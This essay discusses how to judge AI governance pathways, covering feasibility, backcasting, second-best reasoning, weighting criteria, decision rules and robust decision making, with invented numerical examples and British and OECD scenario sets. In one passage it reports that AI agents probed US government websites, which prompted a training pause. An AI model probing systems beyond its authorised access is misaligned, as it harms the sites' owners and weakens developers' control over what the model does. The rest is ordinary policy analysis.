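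The Foresight Institute describes each scenario as "plausible given specific conditions", so a critic should examine those conditions. One condition of d/acc is that falling costs and new sources of income make local energy systems profitable. A reader commenting on the launch post objected that batteries are still far too expensive for storing days' worth of electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. The reader suggested compressed air and pumped water as cheaper large-scale storage. If the reader is right, the d/acc future might still be possible with different technology, but it would be less local.

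A second exchange under the post showed that the goal of Tool AI could mean either a permanent restriction or an interim one. Petrini and Erkers had reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. A commenter found this surprising, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts saw Tool AI as "mostly interim", a way of keeping open the choice to build AGI later, and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent restriction. The two versions need different backcasts, because a permanent restriction needs enforcement that never lapses, while an interim one needs criteria for lifting it.

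The Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* introduces the pathways as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". This phrase implies a base case but gives no start date, rate of progress or list of policies. From this description, a listener can learn why someone might prefer Tool AI to a race, but not how much better Tool AI would be.

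The Institute also arranged questions on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, about milestones in each scenario. It offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters, and forecasters can answer the questions until 2030. Milestones let people notice when events no longer follow a pathway, and they involve people who had no part in writing the scenarios.

Another Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, concerns a public commitment to specific limits, which would fit the Tool AI pathway well. The forecast fell from 20 per cent in October 2025 to 10 per cent by July 2026, but the approaching deadline is enough to explain the fall. If the chance of a pledge had stayed constant from month to month, 20 per cent over 15 months would have shrunk to about 8 per cent over the last five or six. The implied chance for each remaining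 month had therefore, if anything, risen slightly. The 10 per cent forecast also cannot mean that such a pledge would be hard to make, since a chief executive could do it in an afternoon.

### Impossible, improbable and unwilling

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a set of circumstances. On this view, the feasibility of a verified limit on AI capabilities depends on who pursues it, how, and in what circumstances. Such a limit might be feasible for the United States and China together by 2035 but infeasible for Norway alone in 2027.

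They propose two tests. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out completely. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, only make success less likely, and people can change them over time. Subject to those soft constraints, an outcome is more feasible the more probable it is that the agent would bring it about *if the agent tried*. For an outcome that nobody reaches by accident, this gives

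P(outcome) = P(agent tries) × P(success, given that the agent tries)

Most forecasts combine the chance that governments try a policy with the chance that they succeed if they try, and only the second measures feasibility. For example, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* in August 2025 listed a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25 per cent by 2035. The 16 per cent could come from a 20 per cent chance that the two governments seriously try and an 80 per cent chance that they succeed if they do, or from the same figures reversed. In the first case, campaigners should work on persuading the governments, while in the second, engineers should work on verification, because the governments would already be trying and failing.

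In *Utopophobia* (2020), David Estlund distinguishes what people are unable to do from what they are unwilling to do. By his test, someone is able to do a thing if he would tend to succeed were he to try and not give up. Estlund imagines a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to do otherwise, which does not excuse him. Any lecturer is also able to start dancing like a chicken halfway through a lecture, even though this is extremely unlikely to happen.

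A critic who calls an AI pathway infeasible may mean that it is impossible, that it would probably fail, or that the people who could carry it out don't want to. A treaty would be impossible to carry out if it required a program that could decide, for any piece of software, whether it will ever do some specified harmful thing. Results in computability theory going back to Alan Turing show that no such program can exist. A treaty that relies on inspectors finding every hidden data centre is possible but may well fail. If a government could sign and enforce a treaty but dislikes it, the only obstacle is the government's unwillingness.

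Whether an outcome counts as failure or unwillingness depends on who the agent is. An American president may try hard for a treaty and fail because more than a third of the senators vote against it. The senators' unwillingness is a soft constraint on the president, lowering the chance of success, but for the United States as a whole it is a refusal to try. Readers therefore cannot judge a claim that "we" could halt AI development unless they know who "we" are.

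### Three ways of setting feasibility aside

An author who puts desirability before feasibility may mean that she will judge feasibility later, that she will judge it by a looser test, or that it does not matter.

Backcasting in its usual form only postpones the question of feasibility. Process Arts, an online collection of methods, quotes a definition in which the analyst works back from the goal to find out whether the future is physically feasible and which policies would be needed to reach it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends the method for cases where the feasibility of a desired future is unclear, so feasibility does not have to be settled before the work begins.

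Sondeijker and colleagues also loosen the test by allowing combinations of events that "may seem idealistic and improbable from today's perspective", provided they are possible. Similarly, Petrini and Erkers require only that their futures be plausible under stated conditions, which may themselves be unlikely. The milestone forecasts then provide some of the judgement postponed in the scenarios.

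Feasibility does not matter to someone who only wants to know how good a future would be. Estlund argues that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it, and a philosopher may reasonably stop there. A legislator also has to consider feasibility, because she has to decide how to vote. A study that recommends a pathway, as *AI 2040* does, must therefore judge feasibility before making the recommendation, but it can choose the goal first.

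Such a study only needs to delay assessing feasibility. While choosing goals, researchers can use the loose test and discard only what is impossible. Once they have worked out the steps, they need probabilities, because a pathway with a 1 per cent chance of success and one with a 60 per cent chance both pass that test. The consequences of a failed attempt also affect how pathways are ranked.

### The argument for choosing goals first

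The argument that analysts should choose goals before considering feasibility usually rests on three premises. The first is that judgements of feasibility are unreliable. The second is that they favour existing institutions, because people find it hard to imagine others. The third is that advocacy can change what is feasible, so an analyst who drops a goal because it looks infeasible may help make it infeasible.

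There is good reason to distrust judgements of feasibility in AI. The Metaculus list with the 16 per cent forecast also included a nearly identical question about whether both countries would *sign* such a treaty, with forecasts of 26 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2035. A state can sign a treaty without ratifying it, which might explain part of the gap. But only two people had answered the question about signing, compared with 140 for the other, and a reader who saw only that one would have thought a treaty much more likely.

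An unreliable estimate of feasibility is still useful if the analyst gives it a wide enough range. Physical limits are also much easier to judge than what a future Senate would support, so the premise is no reason to ignore them. Above all, judgements of desirability may be just as unreliable. Nobody knows how people would feel in 2035 about living on dividends from robot fleets, whereas forecasters at least find out when they were wrong. The premise would justify putting desirability first only if people judged desirability more reliably than feasibility, and the argument includes no evidence that they do.

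The claim of bias towards the present order is plausible. DPMC tells users of backcasting to explore a range of possible futures first, so that the desired one isn't just a projection of the present. The evidence also favours existing institutions, because they have track records and proposed ones don't. Yet people who design plans are often too optimistic about them, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in their work on the "planning fallacy" in the 1970s. An analyst who skips feasibility removes the first bias but leaves this optimism unchecked. In AI, the present order also includes rapid change, so someone biased towards continuation might underrate a treaty but might also assume that capabilities will keep doubling.

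The Blog of the APA's *Backcasting* (2026) makes the general point that a scenario becomes likelier if enough people work towards it. How much advocacy helps depends on the obstacle. Campaigners can make a government more willing to act, and they can raise money for verification research, but they cannot change a result in computability theory. They can also provoke opponents into organising.

The history of proposals to pause AI development gives the premise mixed support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to a workshop report by Metaculus and the institute. No leading developer paused in response. Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) collected forecasts on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing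 all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In June 2025 forecasters gave this a 2.5 per cent chance. Fifteen months later, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The forecast may well have been right for the months it covered, but it did not show that companies would never pause. An incident prompted the pause rather than a petition, although years of argument about pauses may have made it easier to announce. A normative scenario can similarly be useful as a plan that is ready when an accident suddenly makes governments willing to act.

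Even if all three premises were fully true, they would support only judging feasibility later, not leaving it out. If feasibility judgements are unreliable and advocacy can change the facts, an analyst has reason to postpone the judgement and repeat it, but she still needs it to decide which kind of advocacy could work. The argument also omits a drawback of choosing goals first, which is that people who have spent months describing a future they love are poor judges of its chances. It helps to keep considering several scenarios, as Sondeijker and colleagues advise, to give the feasibility check to people who did not choose the goal, and to decide in advance what would justify dropping that goal.

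### Ought implies can

Philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The objection is that if a halt to frontier AI is infeasible, it makes no sense to say that governments ought to bring it about.

The reply is that the principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses only inability, not reluctance. A man who is merely unwilling to take his rubbish home still ought to do it. If the American and Chinese governments could verify a halt but prefer not to, the principle does not excuse them. A low probability of success does not excuse them from trying either, just as a doctor ought to treat a patient who will probably die.

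The reply is weaker when no single agent can produce the outcome. Estlund describes a patient who needs an operation that one doctor, Slice, must perform, and stitches that only another, Patch, can provide. Cutting without stitching would be worse than leaving the patient alone. Both doctors intend to play golf whatever the other does. Slice ought not to cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice doesn't cut. Each can defend his absence by pointing to the other's, yet the patient dies of something they could have treated together.

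A similar problem arises when two governments each refuse to halt AI development because the other would carry on. Telling each government that it ought to halt is not enough, because halting alone may do harm. A backcast can still identify steps each government can take by itself, such as offering to halt if the other does, or building the inspection system that would make the offer credible. "Humanity should stop" is a judgement about an outcome, and nobody can act on it until it is translated into duties for particular agents.

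### When half a plan is worse than none

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) shows that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for ideal efficiency, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others. Meeting more of the conditions therefore doesn't always bring an economy closer to the ideal. Suppose that efficiency requires every price to equal the cost of producing one more unit, but a railway monopoly charges twice that and nobody can stop it. If bus companies charge exactly their costs, too many travellers will take the bus, so it may be better for bus fares to be above cost as well.

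The same problem arises in AI when an ideal plan has several parts and only some of them are feasible. In an example with invented numbers, two developers are racing to build a dangerous kind of system. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the careful developer finishes first and 40 per cent if the careless one does. At present the careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. The ideal plan is for both to halt until they have better safeguards, which would lower the chance of disaster to 2 per cent.

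| Who halts | Who builds the system first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The careful developer (80%) or the careless one (20%) | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% |
| Only the careful developer | The careless developer | 40% |
| Only the careless developer | The careful developer | 10% |
| Both | Neither, until safeguards improve | 2% |

The risk rises from 16 to 40 per cent if only the careful developer carries out its half of the plan, but falls to 10 per cent if only the careless developer carries out its half. Both cases put half of the ideal into practice, so the result cannot be judged by the number of completed steps.

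The objection is serious for any author who describes an ideal future and then urges readers to adopt whichever parts they can. It is less serious for a backcast that puts the steps in the right order. The plan in the table could begin by binding the careless developer, or make each halt conditional on the other. An analyst can find the right order only by comparing every intermediate stage, as well as the end state, with the base case. Some steps also help whether or not the others are taken. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would probably help in all four rows, and a government could introduce it without waiting for the rest of the plan.

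Companies can misuse the argument, however. Anthropic's 2026 decision that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor fits the second row, where a careful developer's halt lets a less careful one win the race. But the reasoning holds only if the developer that keeps going is the more careful one. Every developer has an interest in believing this about itself, even though it can't be true of them all.

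### Does ranking options require an ideal?

Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a theory of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between the available ways to reduce injustice. People can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Knowing the ideal would not settle the choice either, since options can differ from it in several ways. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red.

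The wine example applies to the two Foresight Institute pathways because the podcast with Erkers considers how they might be combined. A lasting Tool AI future needs somebody who can stop people from building autonomous agents. A d/acc future spreads power and technology among many communities. A mixture could restrict agents but leave nobody able to enforce the restrictions. It could also turn out well if local groups used only defensive tools and a central authority controlled the few largest data centres. An analyst would have to describe the combination and assess it as a separate option, because its quality doesn't follow from the quality of its parts.

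If Sen is right, a legislator choosing between light regulation and a conditional slowdown can compare their likely effects without first deciding what the best possible world with AI would be. Many people who disagree about that world could agree on which of the two laws is better. But a normative scenario need not be an ideal in Sen's sense. Backcasting requires only a target that many people could accept without thinking it perfect, such as the inspectorates of 2036.

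The philosopher A. John Simmons gave a further reply in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). A climber who wants to reach Everest needs to know which of two lower peaks lies on the way, even though he can compare them without knowing about Everest. Suppose a licensing law is better this year than light regulation, but only the three largest developers can afford a licence. They might become rich and influential enough to block any later limit on capabilities. A legislator who compares only this year's effects would vote for the law, but one who has worked back from a limit in 2036 would see the obstacle and might ask for cheaper licences or a clause that lets the government tighten the conditions later. The goal is useful to her only if reaching it is still a real possibility, so she has to judge its feasibility, even if she did not consider feasibility when she chose it.

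## How pathways are ranked

To rank pathways, an analyst who has a base case, some normative alternatives and an idea of how feasible each one is still needs criteria, a judgement of how much each criterion counts, and a rule for choosing when the future is uncertain. Better forecasts don't supply any of these. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions because they have their own objectives, constraints and tolerance for risk.

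### Criteria and weights

Suppose the analyst judges the three simplified pathways by four criteria. Safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. Distribution covers who gets the benefits, and liberty covers what people and companies remain free to do. Concentration of power is how far a few companies, officials or states could come to control everyone else. The scores, which are invented for this example, run from 0 to 100 on each criterion. Higher is always better, so a high score on concentration of power means that power stays dispersed.

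| Criterion | Light regulation | Conditional slowdown | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 60 | 85 |
| Distribution of benefits | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Liberty | 90 | 65 | 30 |
| Dispersal of power | 50 | 55 | 40 |

To get an overall score, she multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 100 per cent.

| Weights | Light regulation | Conditional slowdown | International halt |
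|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 55 | 60 | 48.75 |
| Safety 70%, the others 10% each | 40 | 60 | 70.5 |
| Liberty 70%, the others 10% each | 76 | 63 | 37.5 |

The last two rows rank the pathways in opposite orders, although the forecasts are the same. If the three criteria other than safety are weighted equally, light regulation ranks first when safety has less than 10 per cent of the total weight, the slowdown ranks first between 10 and about 48 per cent, and the halt ranks first above that. Publishing these thresholds is more helpful than publishing a single ranking, because readers can check where their own weights fall.

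A criterion's weight means little until the analyst explains what 0 and 100 stand for on its scale. If 0 on safety is human extinction and 100 is no serious harm, thirty points of safety are worth a great deal of liberty, but they are worth much less if 0 is a few bad accidents a year. So asking people whether safety matters twice as much as liberty makes no sense until they have been told how much of each is at stake.

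The list of criteria also affects the result. Suppose a second analyst splits safety into three criteria, for accidents, misuse and loss of control, gives each pathway its old safety score on all three, and weights the six criteria equally. Safety now has half the total weight, even if she only meant to add detail, and the halt beats the slowdown by 60.8 to 60.

Safety also needs to be defined carefully. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, warns that reducing AI risk is an imperfect proxy for doing good overall. AI might help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics, so the strategy that best reduces AI risk may not best reduce all risk. The period matters too, because a pathway with a constant 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe has a total risk of about 10 per cent over a decade but 63 per cent over a century.

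Adding up weighted scores allows a pathway to make up for terrible safety with excellent liberty. Some AI governance researchers avoid this by ranking goals: first preventing extinction, then preventing permanent authoritarian rule, then keeping room for moral and political progress. Applied strictly, this ranking would justify a large loss of liberty for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, which few people would accept. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion is a milder way to rule out extremes. With a minimum of 35, only the slowdown passes. Lowering it to 30 allows all three pathways to pass, so setting the minimum is as much a value judgement as setting the weights.

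An analyst who sets the weights alone will use her own values, whether or not she notices. Legislators have a better claim to set the weights because voters can remove them from office, but frontier AI also affects people in countries without frontier developers, who can't vote in the countries that have them. Officials can ask the public, as Britain has done in a public engagement exercise on AI, but must then combine the answers. Suppose half the public holds the weights in the second row of the table and half holds those in the third. With the average weights, the slowdown scores 61.5, light regulation 58 and the halt 54. The slowdown is everyone's second choice and may be a fair compromise, but it ranks first here under weights that nobody holds.

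### A grid whose axes are goals

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, discussed four scenarios for global AI governance. It derived them partly from a grid with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. In the ideal scenario the governance system achieves both, and people get trustworthy AI that benefits everyone. In each of two "suboptimal" scenarios it achieves one at the expense of the other, and in the worst case it achieves neither.

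Both axes of the OECD's grid, safety and inclusion, are goals, so anyone who shares them must rank the ideal scenario first and the worst case last, however they weight the two goals. The weights affect only the order of the two middle scenarios. The grid therefore cannot be used to show that achieving both goals is better than achieving neither, because that is a premise. If the axes were uncertain circumstances instead, such as fast or slow technical progress and friendly or hostile relations between states, they would not determine the ranking. An analyst would have to work out how well each policy does in each of the four scenarios, and the results may be unexpected.

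Delegates can still use the grid to discuss what a safe but exclusive world would be like and how governments might slip into one. But it doesn't help them choose a policy, because it shows the result of good governance and not the decisions that produce it. It also leaves open how often the two goals conflict. When a developer lets anyone download a model, researchers in poorer countries gain access to it, but the developer can no longer withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. If most measures involve a similar trade-off, few pathways may reach the ideal corner of the grid.

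Neither axis measures liberty. A world in which one benevolent authority monitors everyone's use of AI and shares the proceeds fairly would therefore count as both safe and inclusive. The OECD did make competitive markets and global power dynamics one of two themes to discuss in each scenario, but the themes don't affect a scenario's place on the grid.

Many people had some influence on the scenarios. An expert group on AI futures, which started with 54 members from at least 21 countries (OECD, 2023), developed scenarios that became a key input to the discussion at a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024 (OECD, 2025). The OECD had also consulted scientists, companies and emerging and developing economies, and it invited non-members, business representatives and trade unionists to the first part of the meeting (OECD, 2024). Only member countries attended the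 second part, on what the OECD itself should do. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That probably made the discussion franker, but it also means that outsiders cannot find out whose values prevailed.

### Separating a policy from the world it runs in

An analyst cannot isolate the effect of policy if the pathways being compared face different circumstances, a problem statisticians call confounding. The example here varies one uncertain fact about technology, the difficulty of alignment, which is the task of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend. The table gives each pathway an invented overall score from 0 to 100 in a world where alignment is easy and in one where it is hard.

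| Pathway | Alignment easy | Alignment hard |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 90 | 10 |
| Conditional slowdown | 75 | 45 |
| International halt | 50 | 60 |

Suppose a writer tells two stories. In one, alignment is hard and a lightly regulated industry loses control of its systems. In the other, alignment is easy and a slowdown leads to a prosperous future. The outcomes score 10 and 75, and a reader may credit the slowdown with all 65 points. But replacing light regulation with a slowdown gains only 35 points if alignment is hard, and loses 15 if it is easy.

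Analysts should run every pathway through the same set of worlds and compare their scores only within the same world. The worlds should differ in things the policies cannot change. The difficulty of alignment mostly qualifies, although a slowdown may give researchers more time to deal with it. The speed of AI progress doesn't, because a halt is meant to reduce it. Analysts can instead sort worlds by how fast AI would improve if nobody intervened.

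A few such facts produce too many possible worlds to think through one by one. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, as described by Convergence Analysis, has five variables that yield 486 combinations. Spending ten minutes on each of three pathways in every combination would take an analyst 243 hours.

Hua and Belfield looked at each variable separately instead. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which have more than 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by finding clusters in experts' forecasts, so the scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts.

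Considering variables one at a time hides how they interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would rather have artificial general intelligence in 20 years than in five, and would rather alignment be easy than hard. But if she knew alignment was easy, she might prefer the earlier date because the benefits would arrive sooner.

### Three strategies compared by timeline and difficulty

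A group of AI governance researchers has compared three strategies under different assumptions about how difficult alignment is and how long it will take to develop AI that can replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically relevant task. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead, which they use to build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes control, or near control, of its AI companies and tries to win the race. A global moratorium stops development above a certain capability level until safeguards catch up.

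The researchers call timelines short if they are under five years and long if they are over 20. They rate the difficulty of alignment on a scale from 1 to 10. At 1 to 3, current techniques are enough; at 4 to 7, techniques that are still experimental would be enough; and at 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

With long timelines they favour cooperation however difficult alignment is, because there is time for research and for institutions to develop. With short timelines and fairly easy alignment, they lean towards strategic advantage, since states have strong incentives to race and a single project could keep dangerous systems from spreading. If alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, they favour the moratorium, because it then makes no difference who wins the race. They also favour it on extremely short timelines even if alignment is easier,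 since society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

This comparison avoids the confounding in the two stories but has its own limits. The researchers judged the strategies qualitatively, without a model or numerical scores. They assumed that all three were feasible in principle and that the reader had no prior preference among them, which they admit is unrealistic. They considered cooperation the easiest strategy to enact and the moratorium the hardest, but left this out of the comparison. Because they gave no probabilities for the different worlds, they could not say which strategy was best overall. They suggest cooperation as a default under uncertainty, partly because governments can move from it to either of the others, whereas an arms race is hard to leave.

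### Choosing without knowing the world

Nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, but readers can still use the table of scores for both cases to choose a pathway. Which pathway they choose depends on their decision rule.

*Maximin* picks the pathway whose worst outcome is best. The lowest scores are 10 for light regulation, 45 for the slowdown and 50 for the halt, so maximin picks the halt.

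*Minimax regret* compares each pathway's score with the best score available in the same world, which is 90 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard. The difference between the two scores is the pathway's regret.

| Pathway | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Conditional slowdown | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| International halt | 40 | 0 | 40 |

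The rule picks the slowdown, which is not the best pathway in either world but is never far behind.

*Expected value* weights each outcome by its probability. If q is the probability that alignment is hard, the pathways are worth:

- light regulation: 90(1 − q) + 10q = 90 − 80q
- conditional slowdown: 75(1 − q) + 45q = 75 − 30q
- international halt: 50(1 − q) + 60q = 50 + 10q

Light regulation and the slowdown have equal expected value when 90 − 80q = 75 − 30q, which gives q = 0.3. The slowdown and the halt have equal expected value when 75 − 30q = 50 + 10q, which gives q = 0.625. Light regulation therefore has the highest expected value if the chance of hard alignment is below 30 per cent, the slowdown if it is between 30 and 62.5 per cent, and the halt if it is higher. Two legislators who put the chance at 35 and 60 per cent can both vote for the slowdown despite their disagreement about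 AI.

Maximin ignores probability, so it would select the halt even if the chance of hard alignment were one in a million. Minimax regret can give a different result when someone adds an option, even if that option isn't selected. Suppose a legislator proposes a permanent ban on frontier AI, which scores 10 if alignment is easy and 90 if it is hard. The ban's largest regret is 80, so it isn't selected. But it raises the best score in the hard world to 90, which raises the slowdown's largest regret to 45, while the halt's stays at 40. Minimax regret now selects the halt instead of the slowdown, although both have the same scores as before.

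Calculating expected value requires a probability that alignment is hard, and experts disagree widely about it. It also requires scores that reflect how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a legislator thinks that light regulation in the hard world could end in human extinction, and therefore scores it at −240 on the same scale. She would then prefer the slowdown to light regulation if the chance of hard alignment exceeded 5 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. People who argue about whether the chance is 10 or 20 per cent may be disagreeing about how bad the worst outcome is.

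### When the attempt may fail

So far the scores have assumed that governments carry out the pathway they choose. If they may fail, the analyst has to value the attempt:

value of trying = p × success + (1 − p) × failed attempt

Here p is the probability that governments succeed if they try. In a separate example, the base case is worth 40, a halt would be worth 90, and governments have a 20 per cent chance of achieving a halt if they try. If a failed attempt would leave the world at 20, trying is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34, which is less than the base case. If a failed attempt would leave the world at 45, trying is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 45 = 54, which is more than the base case.

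Changing the value of a failed attempt has reversed the decision, although the halt is as desirable and as unlikely as before. If failure still left the world at 20, campaigners would have to raise the chance of success from 20 to almost 49 per cent to reach an expected value of 54. At a 20 per cent chance of success, trying beats the base case whenever failure leaves the world above 27.5. If failure leaves the world no worse than the base case, any chance of success justifies trying.

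What would remain if a treaty collapsed is therefore a more important question than whether the treaty is realistic, and debates about realism can overlook it. Governments might be left with trained inspectors, better monitoring of data centres and a habit of talking to each other. They might also have slowed the careful developers while the careless ones caught up. For this reason, the researchers who compared the three strategies think a failed moratorium could be much worse than none. Supporters of a proposal called Plan A, by contrast, claim that even partial implementation would help.

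How good or bad the outcome is if a plan fails also depends on the plan's design. A treaty that takes effect only once every major developer's government has ratified it does not commit careful governments to a halt while others continue. Governments can also agree in advance to fall back on a conditional slowdown if talks fail. Such provisions may be easier to secure than a higher chance of success, but an analyst who scores only the completed halt would miss their benefit.

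### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve many more uncertainties than this example with two worlds and three pathways. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. They also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer another plan. In the example here, the preferred pathway changes at the thresholds of 30 and 62.5 per cent.

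The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California drew up a water plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry it out. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs were at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 cases. Most of the failures came from three conditions together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, at least 3 per cent less of it seeping into the ground, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

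The agency then considered an adaptive plan that would take the same first steps but check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. This alone cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding more water recycling and more storage for dry years to the plan cut the number to 25. Like the adaptive plan, the conditional slowdown sets out in advance what to watch for and what to do. But the water agency could measure its gap fairly easily, whereas the speedup of AI progress at Anthropic is known only within a wide range.

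A second case shows how much a policy assumption can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without the guarantee a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied the share of these owners' losses that Congress would pay from none to all, along with 16 other factors. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions, and that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. A base case for AI that holds policy fixed could mislead in the same way. If governments would impose emergency controls after a disaster, the alternative to a planned slowdown may be a hasty slowdown rather than none.

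*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) names robust decision making as a suitable way to choose which emergency capabilities governments should build. It proposes choosing capabilities that would be valuable in many possible futures or that offer cheap protection against the most severe ones. Choosing capabilities is easier than ranking pathways because a government can fund several capabilities at once. For example, it can train a team to investigate AI accidents and arrange a secure line to developers, but it cannot both halt AI development and leave it alone.

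The method needs a model that links decisions to outcomes, and no good one exists for frontier AI. Hydrologists know roughly how rainfall affects groundwater, but nobody has comparable data on how a licensing law affects the chance that a developer loses control of a system. Companies and states also react to policy, while rainfall does not. Running a poor model thousands of times shows what it implies under many assumptions, but doesn't correct a mistake that all the runs share.

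Another difficulty is that counting futures may bring probabilities back in. The water plan failed in 60 per cent of the cases, but that doesn't mean it had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the number depends on which cases the analysts included. If an ensemble for AI contains 80 futures with easy alignment and 20 with hard alignment, light regulation will look robust, and if the numbers are reversed it won't. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise the general objection that a measure of robustness looks like the kind of probability measure analysts say they don't have, though they think the objection may be answerable. Analysts can at least publish how they chose the futures and check whether a different selection changes the result.

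Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a plan should be good enough in many futures instead of as good as possible overall. They find some support in approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Here each possible world counts as a voter, and a pathway gets one approval for each world in which it does acceptably well. In the alignment example, if "acceptable" means within 20 points of the best score in that world, the slowdown wins with two approvals and the others get one each. If it means a score of at least 50, the halt wins with two and the others get one each. The comparison with voting makes the method easier to defend, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

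Some of the method's developers have said that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, rather than determining the best strategy. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses whether to treat such methods as new criteria for a right decision. It illustrates the methods with planners who test flood walls, find the weaknesses and think of new designs. The example fits a procedure better than a criterion, since the planners benefit mainly by gaining options they didn't have at the start.

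In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends that experts, decision-makers and the public go through this process together. The water agency won support for its plan even from people who doubted climate change, because they didn't have to accept climate change to agree on the plan. But those people all wanted affordable water, whereas a similar process for frontier AI would bring together developers who profit from building the systems, governments that distrust each other and citizens who want the work to stop. Testing could show them where each pathway fails, but they would still have to negotiate what counts as failure.

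## Scenario sets that recommend no future

Much of the scenario work on AI written for governments describes several ways the next few years could go without identifying any as the base case or the preferred future. Officials are invited to test their plans against all of them. These exploratory sets are the main alternative to comparing a base case with normative scenarios. If a policy works well enough in every scenario, officials can adopt it without agreeing on which future is coming or which one they want.

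### Two British sets

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five scenarios, which the Office developed in 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Summit and published in April 2025. The team picked five important and uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Because the experts chose scenarios for their usefulness, a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it is likely.

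The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they leave out any new British government policy, so that a department can add its own and see what changes. The Office admitted it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. It also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, because most of the experts it consulted thought policy would be needed to secure the benefits of AI and control the risks. It described a positive future separately, as a collection of benefits. An official who reads only the five scenarios will therefore never see AI turn out well without new policy. The experts may be right that policy is needed, but the scenarios can't be used as evidence for this because they assume it.

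The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the set in June 2026 and added a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance. The Office also made job losses a separate factor, so that users would not confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six factors. A high score means more of that factor, whether or not that is good.

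| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

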